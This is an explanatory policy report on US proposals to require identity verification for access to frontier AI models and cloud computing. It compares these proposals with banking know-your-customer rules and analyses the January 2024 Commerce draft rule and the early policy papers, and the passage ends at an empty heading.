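# Proposals to Require Identity Verification for Access to Frontier AI Models

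## What a verification mandate would require

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most customers use them over the internet, on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Since 2023, US lawmakers and policy institutes have proposed requiring companies that sell access to these models, or rent out the computers they run on, to verify their customers' identities. The proposals are usually modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule for cloud companies in January 2024, and members of Congress put forward bills in 2026. As of December 2026, no US federal law in force requires companies to verify customers' identities before giving them access to a frontier model.

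### How a customer gets access

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can cut off a customer's access at any time.

Signing up involves little paperwork. In OpenAI's *Developer quickstart*, a new customer creates a key in the account dashboard, stores it on their own computer, installs a small software library, sends a test request, and then buys credits to keep going. The key is a string of characters that the software attaches to each request, much like a password. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company asks for a phone number before it issues the first key but not for later ones.

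According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the company's servers return each answer from its Claude models with an identifier for the organization that owns the API key. Anthropic therefore knows which account a request came from, but it can't tell from the key whether the person using it is an employee, a contractor, a thief or a paying stranger. Anyone drafting a duty to verify "customers" has to decide whether that word means the account holder or the people using the account.

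### Know-your-customer checks at a bank

Banks have dealt with a version of that problem for decades. Congress enacted the Bank Secrecy Act on October 26, 1970, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act* page. The act required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people carrying out transactions and keep a paper trail. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the act, lists later additions, including reports of suspicious activity and stronger customer identification under the Patriot Act, which followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 326 of the Patriot Act required the Treasury to write rules with at least three duties for banks, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions*: verify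 the identity of anyone who opens an account, keep records of the information used, and check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists.

Under *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must have a written customer identification program. Before opening an account, it must collect the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. The identification number is a taxpayer number for Americans and may be a passport number for foreigners.

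The bank then checks the information it has collected, either before the account opens or within a reasonable time afterward. It can look at an unexpired photo ID or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the details with a credit bureau or a public database. It needs only a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. The bank also has to decide in advance when a failed check means refusing the account, what the customer may do with it in the meantime, and when to close it.

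When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, because a certificate of incorporation shows little about who is in charge. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines these as every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it, which makes between one and five people. An individual's indirect holdings are added together. In FinCEN's example, Betty owns 20 percent of the customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another, so her total of 36⅔ percent meets the ownership threshold. Carl has only the 16⅔ percent and does not meet it.

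This step can fail to identify a company's owners. If five partners each own 20 percent, none reaches the ownership threshold, and the bank has to identify only one manager. The bank may also rely on what the company says about its ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. Since February 2026, a bank may skip this step when an existing corporate customer opens another account, unless such doubts arise or its own risk procedures require a new check.

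Screening against sanctions lists comes from a separate body of law. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the sanctions programs. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, part of the bank examiners' manual, distinguishes them from the terrorist-list check in the identification rule. Sanctions bind every American person and company, not only banks, so an AI developer incorporated in the United States already has to comply. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes the liability as strict in many cases, meaning that a company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. In January 2025, the maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation. The prohibition also covers unlisted companies if sanctioned persons together own half or more of them. OFAC does not prescribe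 a single method of compliance but encourages companies to build a program suited to their risks. Most companies that do so screen names with software.

After verifying a customer, the bank must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its records of how it verified them for five years after making those records. It also monitors the account, using what it learned at the start as a baseline for judging whether later activity looks suspicious. The Treasury called this baseline the customer risk profile in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* in the Federal Register (2016). For example, a bank needs to know that a customer is a bakery to recognize that large wire transfers abroad are unusual for it.

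*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to report suspicious transactions of at least $5,000 within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or 60 days if it has no suspect yet. The grounds include suspected crime, as well as a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, if the bank looks into it and cannot explain it. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one.

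People often use "KYC" for the first of these steps alone, but regulators do not. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification* reminds banks that the identification program is only one part of a larger compliance program. A proposal to require "KYC" for AI could therefore mean a passport check at sign-up or the full compliance program, which differ greatly in cost and reach.

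### Four duties and three possible bearers

It helps to break the proposals down into what they would make a company do:

- Verify: establish who the customer is, check the evidence and, for a company, find the beneficial owner.
- Record: keep the identity details and the evidence for a set period, so that officials can examine them.
- Report: send the government a suspicious-use report when a customer's activity suggests a crime or a security threat.
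- Refuse: deny or withdraw access for certain customers.

A law can impose any of these without the others. Sanctions law, for example, requires companies to refuse certain people but leaves each company to work out how to identify them. Some proposals would impose all of them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies verify customers who use very large amounts of computing power, keep records, report those who match "high-risk" profiles drawn up by the government, and deny access to entities of concern.

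Reporting is probably the hardest duty to carry over from banking. Bank transactions have dollar amounts, so a rule can exempt those below a threshold from reporting. The price of a request to an AI model does not indicate how dangerous the request is, so a mandate would have to define suspicious use in some other way or leave the definition to an agency.

A mandate would also have to specify who carries the duties. A cloud provider selling infrastructure as a service rents out computing power on which customers run software of their choice, including software that trains new models. It can tell from its billing data how much computing each customer uses, as Egan and Heim point out, without inspecting the work itself. A model developer selling answers through its API handles the requests and answers on its own systems, so it is better placed to notice a customer asking for help with a weapon.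 A reseller passes on access to another company's cloud service or model, with or without permission. The upstream company sees the reseller's account but may not see the people using it.

One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon rents out computing power and also offers Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, where customers sign in through Amazon's system and pay Amazon. A law that required "the developer" to verify identities would have to specify whether Anthropic must identify Bedrock's customers.

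Banking law lets a bank rely on another financial institution's identity checks if doing so is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises that institution under the same anti-money-laundering rules, and the institution certifies every year, under contract, that it has an anti-money-laundering program and will do the checks. Resellers of AI models have no comparable supervisor, so a developer that relied on a reseller's checks today would have only the reseller's promise and whatever it could enforce in a contract.

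### Two aims, and the different people they concern

Supporters want to prevent dangerous misuse and to deny AI capabilities to foreign rivals. Egan and Heim argued for both. They warned that future models might enable non-experts to design biological weapons, and pointed out that Chinese organizations could use the cloud to access advanced chips that US export controls stopped them from buying.

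*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's thinking on misuse, which it defines as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. One remedy it proposes is to restrict models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and to particular uses. The paper presents this as a safeguard for a developer to adopt, and a mandate would turn some version of it into law. Nover reported in *Banking rules are coming to AI* that the Commerce Department wanted its cloud rule of January 2024 to stop foreign entities from using American cloud services to harm US infrastructure or national security, including by training large AI models.

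The two aims sometimes overlap, since a foreign intelligence service might want a model's help with a cyberattack, but they require checks on different people. A test of foreign ownership would not stop an American with a valid driver's license who plans to make a pathogen. Catching that person requires checking domestic as well as foreign customers, identifying the actual user as well as the account holder, and assessing the user's qualifications and intentions. People without access to the dangerous capabilities could be exempt from these checks.

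A rival AI laboratory presents nearly the opposite case. Its engineers may have spotless records, and each of their requests may be harmless on its own. Verification would therefore depend mostly on identifying the beneficial owner, meaning who owns or directs the customer, and from where. A mandate aimed only at such rivals could exempt Americans if the provider could tell who was American. It could hardly exempt ordinary uses, because a rival may gain a good deal from them. In adversarial distillation, for example, a company collects a model's answers in bulk, without permission, to train a competing model.

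### Statutes, regulations, orders and voluntary checks

The proposals also differ in legal force. A statute is a law that Congress has passed, and a bill is a draft statute that binds nobody. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under a power granted by statute, normally after publishing a draft for comment. Section 326 of the Patriot Act is a statute, and the identification rule for banks is the regulation the Treasury wrote to carry it out. A draft regulation has no force until the agency adopts it as a final rule. For example, FinCEN (2026) invited comments until June 9 on a draft that would let banks concentrate their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk customers.

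An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can lead to duties for private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The statute used for dealings with foreigners is often the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows restrictions in a declared national emergency and underlies most US sanctions. A mandate based on IEEPA can be directed at foreign customers, but one meant to catch domestic misuse would need other authority, most plainly a new statute.

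Guidance explains how an agency interprets its rules or recommends good practice. FinCEN's answers on beneficial ownership and OFAC's advice to set up a compliance program are both guidance. A company that ignores OFAC's advice breaks no law unless it deals with a sanctioned party, but OFAC may be more lenient toward a violator that had a good program.

Some developers already verify some customers voluntarily. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as of October 2026 the company may ask for business documents, a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie before giving access to certain products or models. Customers who are not approved keep any existing access.

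Under a voluntary scheme, the company decides whom to check, what counts as proof and what happens after a failed check, and it can change those decisions. A customer it turns away can try a competitor that asks for less. A bank has much less discretion, because federal examiners review its compliance and failing to report suspicious transactions may break the law. In practice, the line between choice and obligation is a little blurred. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives "legal obligations" as one reason for its checks, alongside preventing abuse and enforcing its own policies, but does not name the obligations. Sanctions law is an obvious candidate, though it prohibits companies from serving certain customers and does not require them to ask anyone for a passport.

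## 2021 to January 2024: the cloud rule that later proposals copy

The US government first tried to extend customer identification from banks to computing because of hackers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule for cloud companies. President Biden added AI training to the task in October 2023, and Commerce published a draft in January 2024. The draft never took effect, but it spelled out specific know-your-customer (KYC) duties for computing, and later proposals copied much of its structure.

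### Two executive orders

Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. The order rests on IEEPA and on a national emergency over foreign hacking that dates from April 2015. It targets foreign hackers who rent servers from American cloud companies, use them for an attack, and move to other servers before investigators can obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers make this easier. O'Brien (2021), then the national security adviser, called the situation a "loophole" that the order would close.

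Commerce had 180 days to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. The order, which did not mention AI, also called for a power to bar certain foreign customers.

Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021 it published an advance notice, which an agency uses to seek the public's views before drafting a rule. The Department of Commerce (2021) asked, among other things, whether fraud-prevention methods from industries such as finance could help cloud companies spot fake names and documents. It received 21 comments. Commenters said providers normally asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment, and had no uniform practice beyond that.

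Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) told Commerce to make developers of powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests. It also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models and to make sure that their foreign resellers check identities. None of this would have required a developer to identify the people using its finished model through an API. The order was rescinded on January 20, 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

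### Deciding who is foreign

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Department of Commerce agency that runs US export controls, published the draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Department of Commerce, 2024), on January 29, 2024. It has a long preamble explaining the agency's intentions, followed by the text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations. Only the latter would bind companies, and the preamble does not always match it.

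A provider would first have to work out whether a customer is a "U.S. person." The term covers US citizens and lawful permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese student renting a server from a dormitory in Ohio would therefore count as a U.S. person, but would no longer count as one after moving back to China.

The provider would also have to check who owns or controls a corporate customer. The draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. If any beneficial owner is foreign, the identity checks would apply even when the customer is a Delaware corporation. The ownership threshold matches the one in banking, but a bank needs to name only one person who runs the company, while the draft doesn't limit the number.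 Commerce did not define "substantial control" and asked commenters what it should mean.

This matters most for subsidiaries. If a large foreign technology company sets up an American subsidiary, and no individual owns more than a few percent of the parent, the subsidiary is a US person with no beneficial owner by shareholding. Whether the rule applies to it then depends on whether someone abroad, perhaps the parent's chief executive, has "substantial control."

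The rule no longer applies to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. But a provider can't know this without asking, and it would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be American. The rule would therefore affect American customers too, though how much is unclear. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that providers would collect the same minimum details from all prospective customers and then verify only the foreign ones, but the binding text requires those details only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. It lets the provider choose what information to use to determine who is American.

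### Collecting, checking and keeping the details

Each provider would need a written customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. From every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner it would have to obtain at least:

- the full legal name or, for a company, every name it does business under
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
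- for a company, the country or state whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet (IP) addresses that the customer uses to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The 2021 order had also listed a national identification number. Commerce left it out after commenters persuaded it that checking such numbers would be too burdensome and was not needed to verify identity. The draft also doesn't ask for a date of birth, so it requires less than the bank rule on both points.

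The log of IP addresses goes further than anything in the bank's list. It would give investigators a record of where and when someone used the account, which may help them more than a name if the name is false. The text awkwardly lists the log among the details a provider must obtain before opening an account, when there are no visits to record yet. Commerce presumably meant the provider to keep updating the log after the account opens.

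The provider could verify identities with documents, other methods such as database checks, or both. The draft does not require any particular document. The provider would have to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, the same standard as in the bank rule. When a company opens an account and the ordinary checks fail or raise doubts, the provider would also have to seek more information about the individuals behind it.

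Unlike the bank rule, the cloud rule would require providers to have procedures for verifying customers before opening an account. But it would also let providers set terms for using an account while verification continues, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Commerce asked commenters whether it should allow this early access at all, so it had probably not decided.

A failed check would not automatically lead to refusal. The provider would have to decide in advance when to turn a customer away, when to close an existing account, and how a legitimate customer could get a mistake corrected. It would also have to give Commerce the number of unverified foreign accounts and the date on which it would close each one if the customer remained unverified.

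Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closes or last uses the account, compared with five years for a bank customer's identifying details. They would store the records themselves, restrict employees' access to them, and use protections such as encryption. Commerce would not routinely receive the names of all foreign customers. The stated purpose of the records is to have information available when law enforcement requests it. Providers would also recheck the information periodically and require customers to report new beneficial owners.

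### Resellers and yearly certification

An American reseller would count as a provider and have the same duties, although it could adopt the identification program of the company whose service it resells. Foreign resellers are harder for Commerce to reach, so the draft regulates them through their American suppliers. A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that maintain an identification program meeting the same minimum standards, and would have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request.

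If a provider received evidence that a foreign reseller was not running its program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The American provider would in effect supervise its foreign resellers through its contracts and the threat of termination, a job that a federal regulator does for similar arrangements between banks.

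Every provider would certify its program to Commerce at the start and then every year. The first filing would describe how the provider verifies foreign customers, how it detects malicious activity, and how it would notice someone training a large AI model. It would also give the number of customers and list all foreign resellers. In later years the provider would attest that it had reviewed the program, updated it for new services and threats, and recorded how it resolved each failed verification. A new provider would have to file before opening its first account for a foreign customer.

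Commerce could inspect the programs, point out shortcomings and request audits. It would not approve each program in advance, though it asked whether it should. The agency would therefore learn about the programs mostly from the providers' own descriptions, unless it chose to investigate a provider.

### An exemption for watching accounts instead

A provider could avoid the identification program by running an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program," a written program for detecting and responding to signs of malicious activity, which the draft calls red flags. A red flag might be a suspicious identity document, unusual account activity, or a complaint from a victim. The provider might respond by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, closing the account, or notifying the police. Senior management or the board would have to approve and oversee the program.

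The Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to grant the exemption, in consultation with the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. The Secretary would consider whether the provider cooperates with law enforcement and joins efforts to share information about abuse, and could revoke the exemption at any time.

A good argument for this alternative is that a hacker who passes an identity check with a stolen passport may still give himself away by what he does with the server. But an exempt provider might have little to offer investigators who later want to know who rented a machine, which is the problem the 2021 order was meant to solve. The exemption would not remove the duty to report AI training.

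The draft would require a provider to describe its process for reporting malicious activity to the authorities, and to follow that process when it found such activity at a foreign reseller. Outside the exemption, it would not generally require providers to file suspicious-use reports like those banks file. Commerce asked whether the final rule should require providers to report red flags to the government, but did not propose this.

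### Barring customers and punishing providers

The Secretary could use either of two "special measures" to order providers to refuse foreign customers or impose conditions on them. One would apply to a foreign country where a significant number of people offer or obtain American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The other would apply to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before acting, the Secretary would consult other departments, weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers, and issue a written determination. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

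The proposal is unclear about when providers would have to comply. According to the preamble, a determination would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the binding text, the Secretary would impose the measure immediately, but providers would have 180 days to act on it, long enough for a hacker to rent and abandon many servers.

To impose these measures, the Secretary would need evidence of malicious cyber activity, meaning attempts to compromise computer systems or the information on them. Training a competing AI model does not by itself count, so a foreign laboratory could appear in repeated reports to Commerce without giving the Secretary grounds for a special measure. Commerce could still recommend precautions to the provider, or review the transaction under separate powers over technology supply chains.

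The penalties come from IEEPA. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater, so the maximum for a $100 million training contract would be $200 million. Willful violators would face criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Violations would include failing to run an identification program, missing a certification and continuing to deal with a noncompliant foreign reseller.

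### Reports on foreign customers who train large models

The draft's second main duty would apply to far fewer customers. A US cloud provider would have to report any transaction with or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. These capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, planning attacks and generating disinformation. The provider would have to report the transaction even if the customer intended no harm.

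The duty begins when the provider has "knowledge" of the transaction. The Department of Commerce took this term from export control law, where it includes being aware that something is highly likely, and where deliberately ignoring the facts can count as knowledge. A provider therefore could not avoid the duty by choosing not to examine an obviously very large order for processors.

Which models count as large depends on technical conditions that Commerce planned to publish separately. The draft has no numerical threshold for computing power. Biden's order supplied a temporary one: training had to require more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations and take place on a cluster of connected machines in one data center capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The smallest qualifying cluster would need almost twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed to perform that many operations,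 and longer in practice.

The draft illustrates the duty with four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the recipient will use them to train such a model. In a third, a model is too small to report at first but becomes reportable when changes during training give the American company reason to believe that it will qualify. In the last, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in someone else's building, and the company doing the training must report it.

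A provider would have to report a transaction within 15 days of its occurring or of learning about it. Because the draft defines a transaction to include proposed ones, the deadline could pass before training starts. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce could then ask for more information, which would be due within another 15 days. The provider could let the customer train a model without waiting for permission.

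The report would contain the customer's identity, ultimate beneficial owner, address, payment details, contact information and IP addresses. It would also cover:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the type of AI processor and other information on training practices
- how the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, will be stored and protected
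- any security incidents in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to weights or source code.

A cloud company can estimate computing use from its own records, but it may not know how a customer protects its model weights or whether the customer had a break-in three years ago, and would have to ask. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. That would make the duty practical, but providers would then depend mainly on customers to report facts that some would want to hide.

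### Commerce's estimates of reach and cost

Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect. Its low estimate was 25, the core group of cloud providers operating in the United States. Its high estimate was 1,837, which it reached by adding all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census figures. The agency acknowledged that most of those resellers probably did not sell cloud services. It also believed that four large providers dominated the market.

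Commerce's estimates of the yearly cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million, with one-time expenses spread over ten years. The number of companies explains only part of the difference. Commerce also assumed that a provider would open 100 accounts subject to the rule each year in the low estimate and 1,000 in the high one. It allowed about 20 minutes of a manager's time for each account, at a cost of $39.

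Even the high figure for accounts looks small for a global cloud company. An average across 1,837 businesses may hide this, but the low estimate covers only the core providers, for which 100 new foreign customers a year is hard to believe. The calculation counts only managers' and lawyers' working time, leaving out possible costs such as identity-checking software and lost customers. It also covers checks on new accounts only, although the preamble mentions collecting details from existing customers too.

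Commerce could not put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. It argued that cyberattacks are costly and that better records would help stop them, but did not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent. Its figures are rough estimates of paperwork costs under stated assumptions, so they are not enough to judge whether the rule would be worth it.

### Software that is "not predefined"

All these duties depend on the definition of infrastructure as a service, which the draft took from the 2021 order. Trump signed that order before selling access to large AI models through an API was a major business. To meet the definition, a service, including a free trial, must provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and the customer must be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined."

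A rented server meets both conditions. The customer chooses the operating system and can install a web shop, a weather simulation or a program for training AI. An online payroll service also provides processing and storage, but it doesn't meet the second condition because the customer can use only the seller's payroll program. The same reasoning would exclude an ordinary model API, because the customer can write any prompt but the provider supplies the software that answers it.

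Commerce made this less certain in the preamble, where it wrote that the definition includes every service whose customers pay someone else for access to hardware they don't manage themselves. Under that description, the payroll service and a model API would both qualify. Commerce also listed domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, among the services it thought the definition covered. Customers don't normally install their own software on such a service, so Commerce seems to have applied the second condition loosely or not at all.

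Two days after Trump signed the 2021 order, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that KYC-type requirements could reach many technology companies. Later that year, some commenters asked Commerce to exclude companies that sell only finished software or development platforms over the internet. The draft does not expressly exclude them, but the narrower reading of the definition is stronger because the binding text includes the condition about software and omits the broad description.

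### One company, three ways of using AI

Consider a Brazilian company whose owners and managers all live in Brazil. It uses American AI services in three ways, one after another.

The company first rents several hundred processors from an American cloud provider and trains a language model with its own software. This is plainly infrastructure as a service. Before opening the account, the provider would have to collect and verify the identities of the company and its beneficial owners. It would then have to keep the records and include the company in its yearly certification. These duties apply whatever the size of the model, but a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be a hundred times too small to require a training report under the temporary threshold in Biden's order. If the company rented the same processors through a reseller in Portugal, the reseller would check its identity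 under the American provider's supervision.

Next, the company fine-tunes a model hosted by an American developer. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples, to adapt it to a task. The company uploads a file of customer-service conversations, the developer's software runs the training, and the company uses the adapted model through the API. The company has supplied data but no software, so on the narrower reading this is not infrastructure as a service, and the developer would not have to verify anyone. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the adapted model did not exist when the company signed up and is in a sense software built for the company. But the company does not control the operating system or the programs running on the machine, and the draft treats such control as typical of infrastructure customers.

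The result may also depend on where the company buys the service. If a single Amazon account gives access to both hosted models and rented servers, Amazon would have to verify the Brazilian company before opening the account, even if the company never rented a server. A developer that sells only access to its own models would not have to verify the company.

The duty to report training is even harder to apply here. The draft defines training as any process in which a model uses computing power to learn from data, which includes fine-tuning. The duty falls on infrastructure providers, but reportable transactions are not limited to sales of infrastructure, and two of Commerce's examples involve an American company training a model for a foreign customer. A company that rents out servers and fine-tunes models might therefore have to report the fine-tuning, while a developer without a cloud business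 would not.

The draft is unclear about whether the computing threshold applies to fine-tuning alone or to all the training behind the finished model. It defines the trigger by the model's properties, but the report must include the operations used in the training run. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into the original model, so it would fall far below the threshold if only the new training counted. A few hours of fine-tuning a frontier model could be reportable if the original training counted too. Commerce could have settled this in the technical conditions it planned to publish.

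In the third case, the company only sends prompts to a hosted model and receives answers. It deploys no software and trains nothing, so on the narrower reading neither the identity duties nor the training report would apply. The preamble's broad description leaves some doubt about identity checks. There is also doubt if the API includes a sandbox, a closed-off space on the provider's machines where customers can run their own code. The sandbox might meet the condition about software that is not predefined, even if most customers use the API only for answers.

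The Brazilian company could also send millions of prompts and save the answers as training data for its own model. If it then trained that model on rented American processors, the cloud provider would have to identify it and, above the threshold, report the training. If it trained the model on machines in Brazil, no American cloud company would be involved. The draft would not clearly require the developer that supplied the answers to find out who was collecting them. The sale of those answers might not count as a transaction that "could result" in training, and in all four of Commerce's examples the American company either supplies the computing power or does the training itself.

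## 2023 and 2024: the first policy papers and bills

While the Commerce Department worked on its cloud rule, Microsoft, a few think tank researchers and some legislators proposed their own customer checks. These were aimed mainly at people training powerful AI models, whereas the 2021 order had been aimed at hackers who rent servers. Most of the proposals placed the duties on companies that sell or rent out computing power, and few would have affected customers who only used a finished model through an API.

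### Microsoft: know the cloud, the customer and the content

In May 2023, *Governing AI*, by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, extended the banks' KYC principle to AI under the name "KY3C." Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud, meaning they could run those models only in licensed data centers. Companies would in some cases have to know their customers, which is the only one of the three duties that concerns customers' identities. The public would be able to "know the content" because AI-generated material such as videos would carry a label.

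That duty would apply in situations such as "sensitive uses" and would fall on whichever company deals directly with the customer, whether a model developer, an application provider or a cloud operator. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service gives customers access to OpenAI's GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft rather than OpenAI would have to identify them. If one of those customers sold hospitals a chatbot built on GPT-4, that customer would have to identify the hospitals, and Microsoft would not.

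Elsewhere in the same document, Smith assigned the duty to the cloud operator running the model, and wrote that who should collect and keep customers' data needed more thought. The two versions place the duty on the same company when the cloud operator also sells the access, as Microsoft does, but on different companies when a developer sells access directly and runs its model on another company's machines.

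The customer checks were a small part of a larger plan. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to require licenses for the most capable models. Smith endorsed the idea and also proposed licensing the data centers that run those models. Operators of licensed data centers might also have to tell a regulator when a customer used enough computing power for a large training run. Microsoft could afford such licenses more easily than most of its competitors, but Smith wrote that companies other than the giant cloud providers should be able to qualify.

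### Why Egan and Heim chose compute providers

In July 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, recommended "Know Your Customer"-style checks on people using large amounts of computing power. It also recommended that the government track data centers capable of producing frontier models. In October, Egan and Heim proposed a detailed "Know Your Customer" scheme.

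The first proposals responded to a gap in the October 2022 export controls that let Chinese companies use restricted AI chips through the cloud. In July 2023, Representative Jeff Jackson introduced a bill to prohibit companies from supporting such remote use by actors in China or Macau. Such a ban requires providers to refuse customers but only implies verification, since providers can't turn away Chinese customers without finding out which customers are Chinese.

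Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to make American cloud companies lose business and encourage China to build its own alternatives. They also thought remote access gave the United States more control than chip sales did. Once a chip is in China, the seller can't take it back or decide how its owner uses it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and stop the service at any time.

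The authors also had domestic reasons to focus on cloud companies. Few developers could afford to build their own data centers, so most rented from a small number of providers, many of them American. Checking those providers' largest customers would show the government who was developing frontier models. If Congress later made safety practices mandatory, a provider could ask for proof that a customer followed them before renting out a large cluster. The scheme therefore covers both American and foreign customers. The authors suggested that it might eventually also cover chip sellers and companies that train models on their own machines.

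### A threshold based on GPT-4

The scheme would apply only to customers using at least as much computing power as developers had needed to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, two of the leading models of the time. At first this would affect only a handful of models. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the affected customers could presumably afford the cost of complying. But the computing power needed for training was doubling every six to twelve months, so the number of affected customers would grow.

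Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Developers might use better algorithms to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, which would justify lowering the threshold. The government could raise it if society became better at handling such models.

A provider can't be sure in advance how much computing a customer will use. The authors thought this would rarely matter, because a customer who needs thousands of scarce chips has to reserve them ahead of time and negotiate with a sales team. For customers who add capacity gradually, they proposed warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

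They also expected few borderline cases, since most AI projects use either far less computing power than a frontier model or about as much. But they wrote in a footnote that developers run many experiments besides the final training run, and may use two to four times as much computing power in total as that run alone. A provider that added up a customer's chip hours could therefore flag a model a quarter of the intended size.

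### What providers would check and report

The proposed identity checks go further than the Commerce draft of January 2024. A corporate customer would provide proof of incorporation, its governing documents, a tax number or equivalent, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, the provider would also collect:

- full name and any aliases
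- date and place of birth
- nationality and home address
- a government-issued identification number.

The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the customer wanted the computing power for, and investigate anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as usage typical of training by a customer who had said it would only run finished models. It would also record each decision to provide or deny computing power above the threshold.

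Providers already have some of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a later paper on regulating AI through compute providers, lists names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and access times among the data they collect. But a provider may never have checked the names it has on file, and a billing address doesn't show who owns a corporate customer.

The reporting duty would depend on "high-risk" profiles that the government would define. Egan and Heim suggested several factors. Some are simple list checks, such as whether the customer appears on the Treasury's sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. Others require judgment:

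- owners, directors or board members with significant ties to a country of concern
- IP addresses in such a country, or large amounts of data going to or from it
- an unclear source of funding
- a request for much more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

The last factor could apply to an honest American company attempting a record-breaking training run. This fits the authors' wish to give the government early warning of sudden advances, but it means that a report under this scheme, unlike most bank reports, would not necessarily imply suspicion of wrongdoing.

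Under the proposal, a match would lead to a report but not automatically to a refusal. To provide for refusals, Commerce would change its export rules so that organizations on the Entity List would need a license to rent computing power above the threshold. The government could also order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer who violated the scheme.

They thought the president could introduce all this by executive order, perhaps by building on the 2021 order. Every cloud customer covered by that order would face a light check, and those above the threshold would face a thorough one. Covering chip sellers or companies' own data centers would probably require a new order.

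### Limits the authors admit

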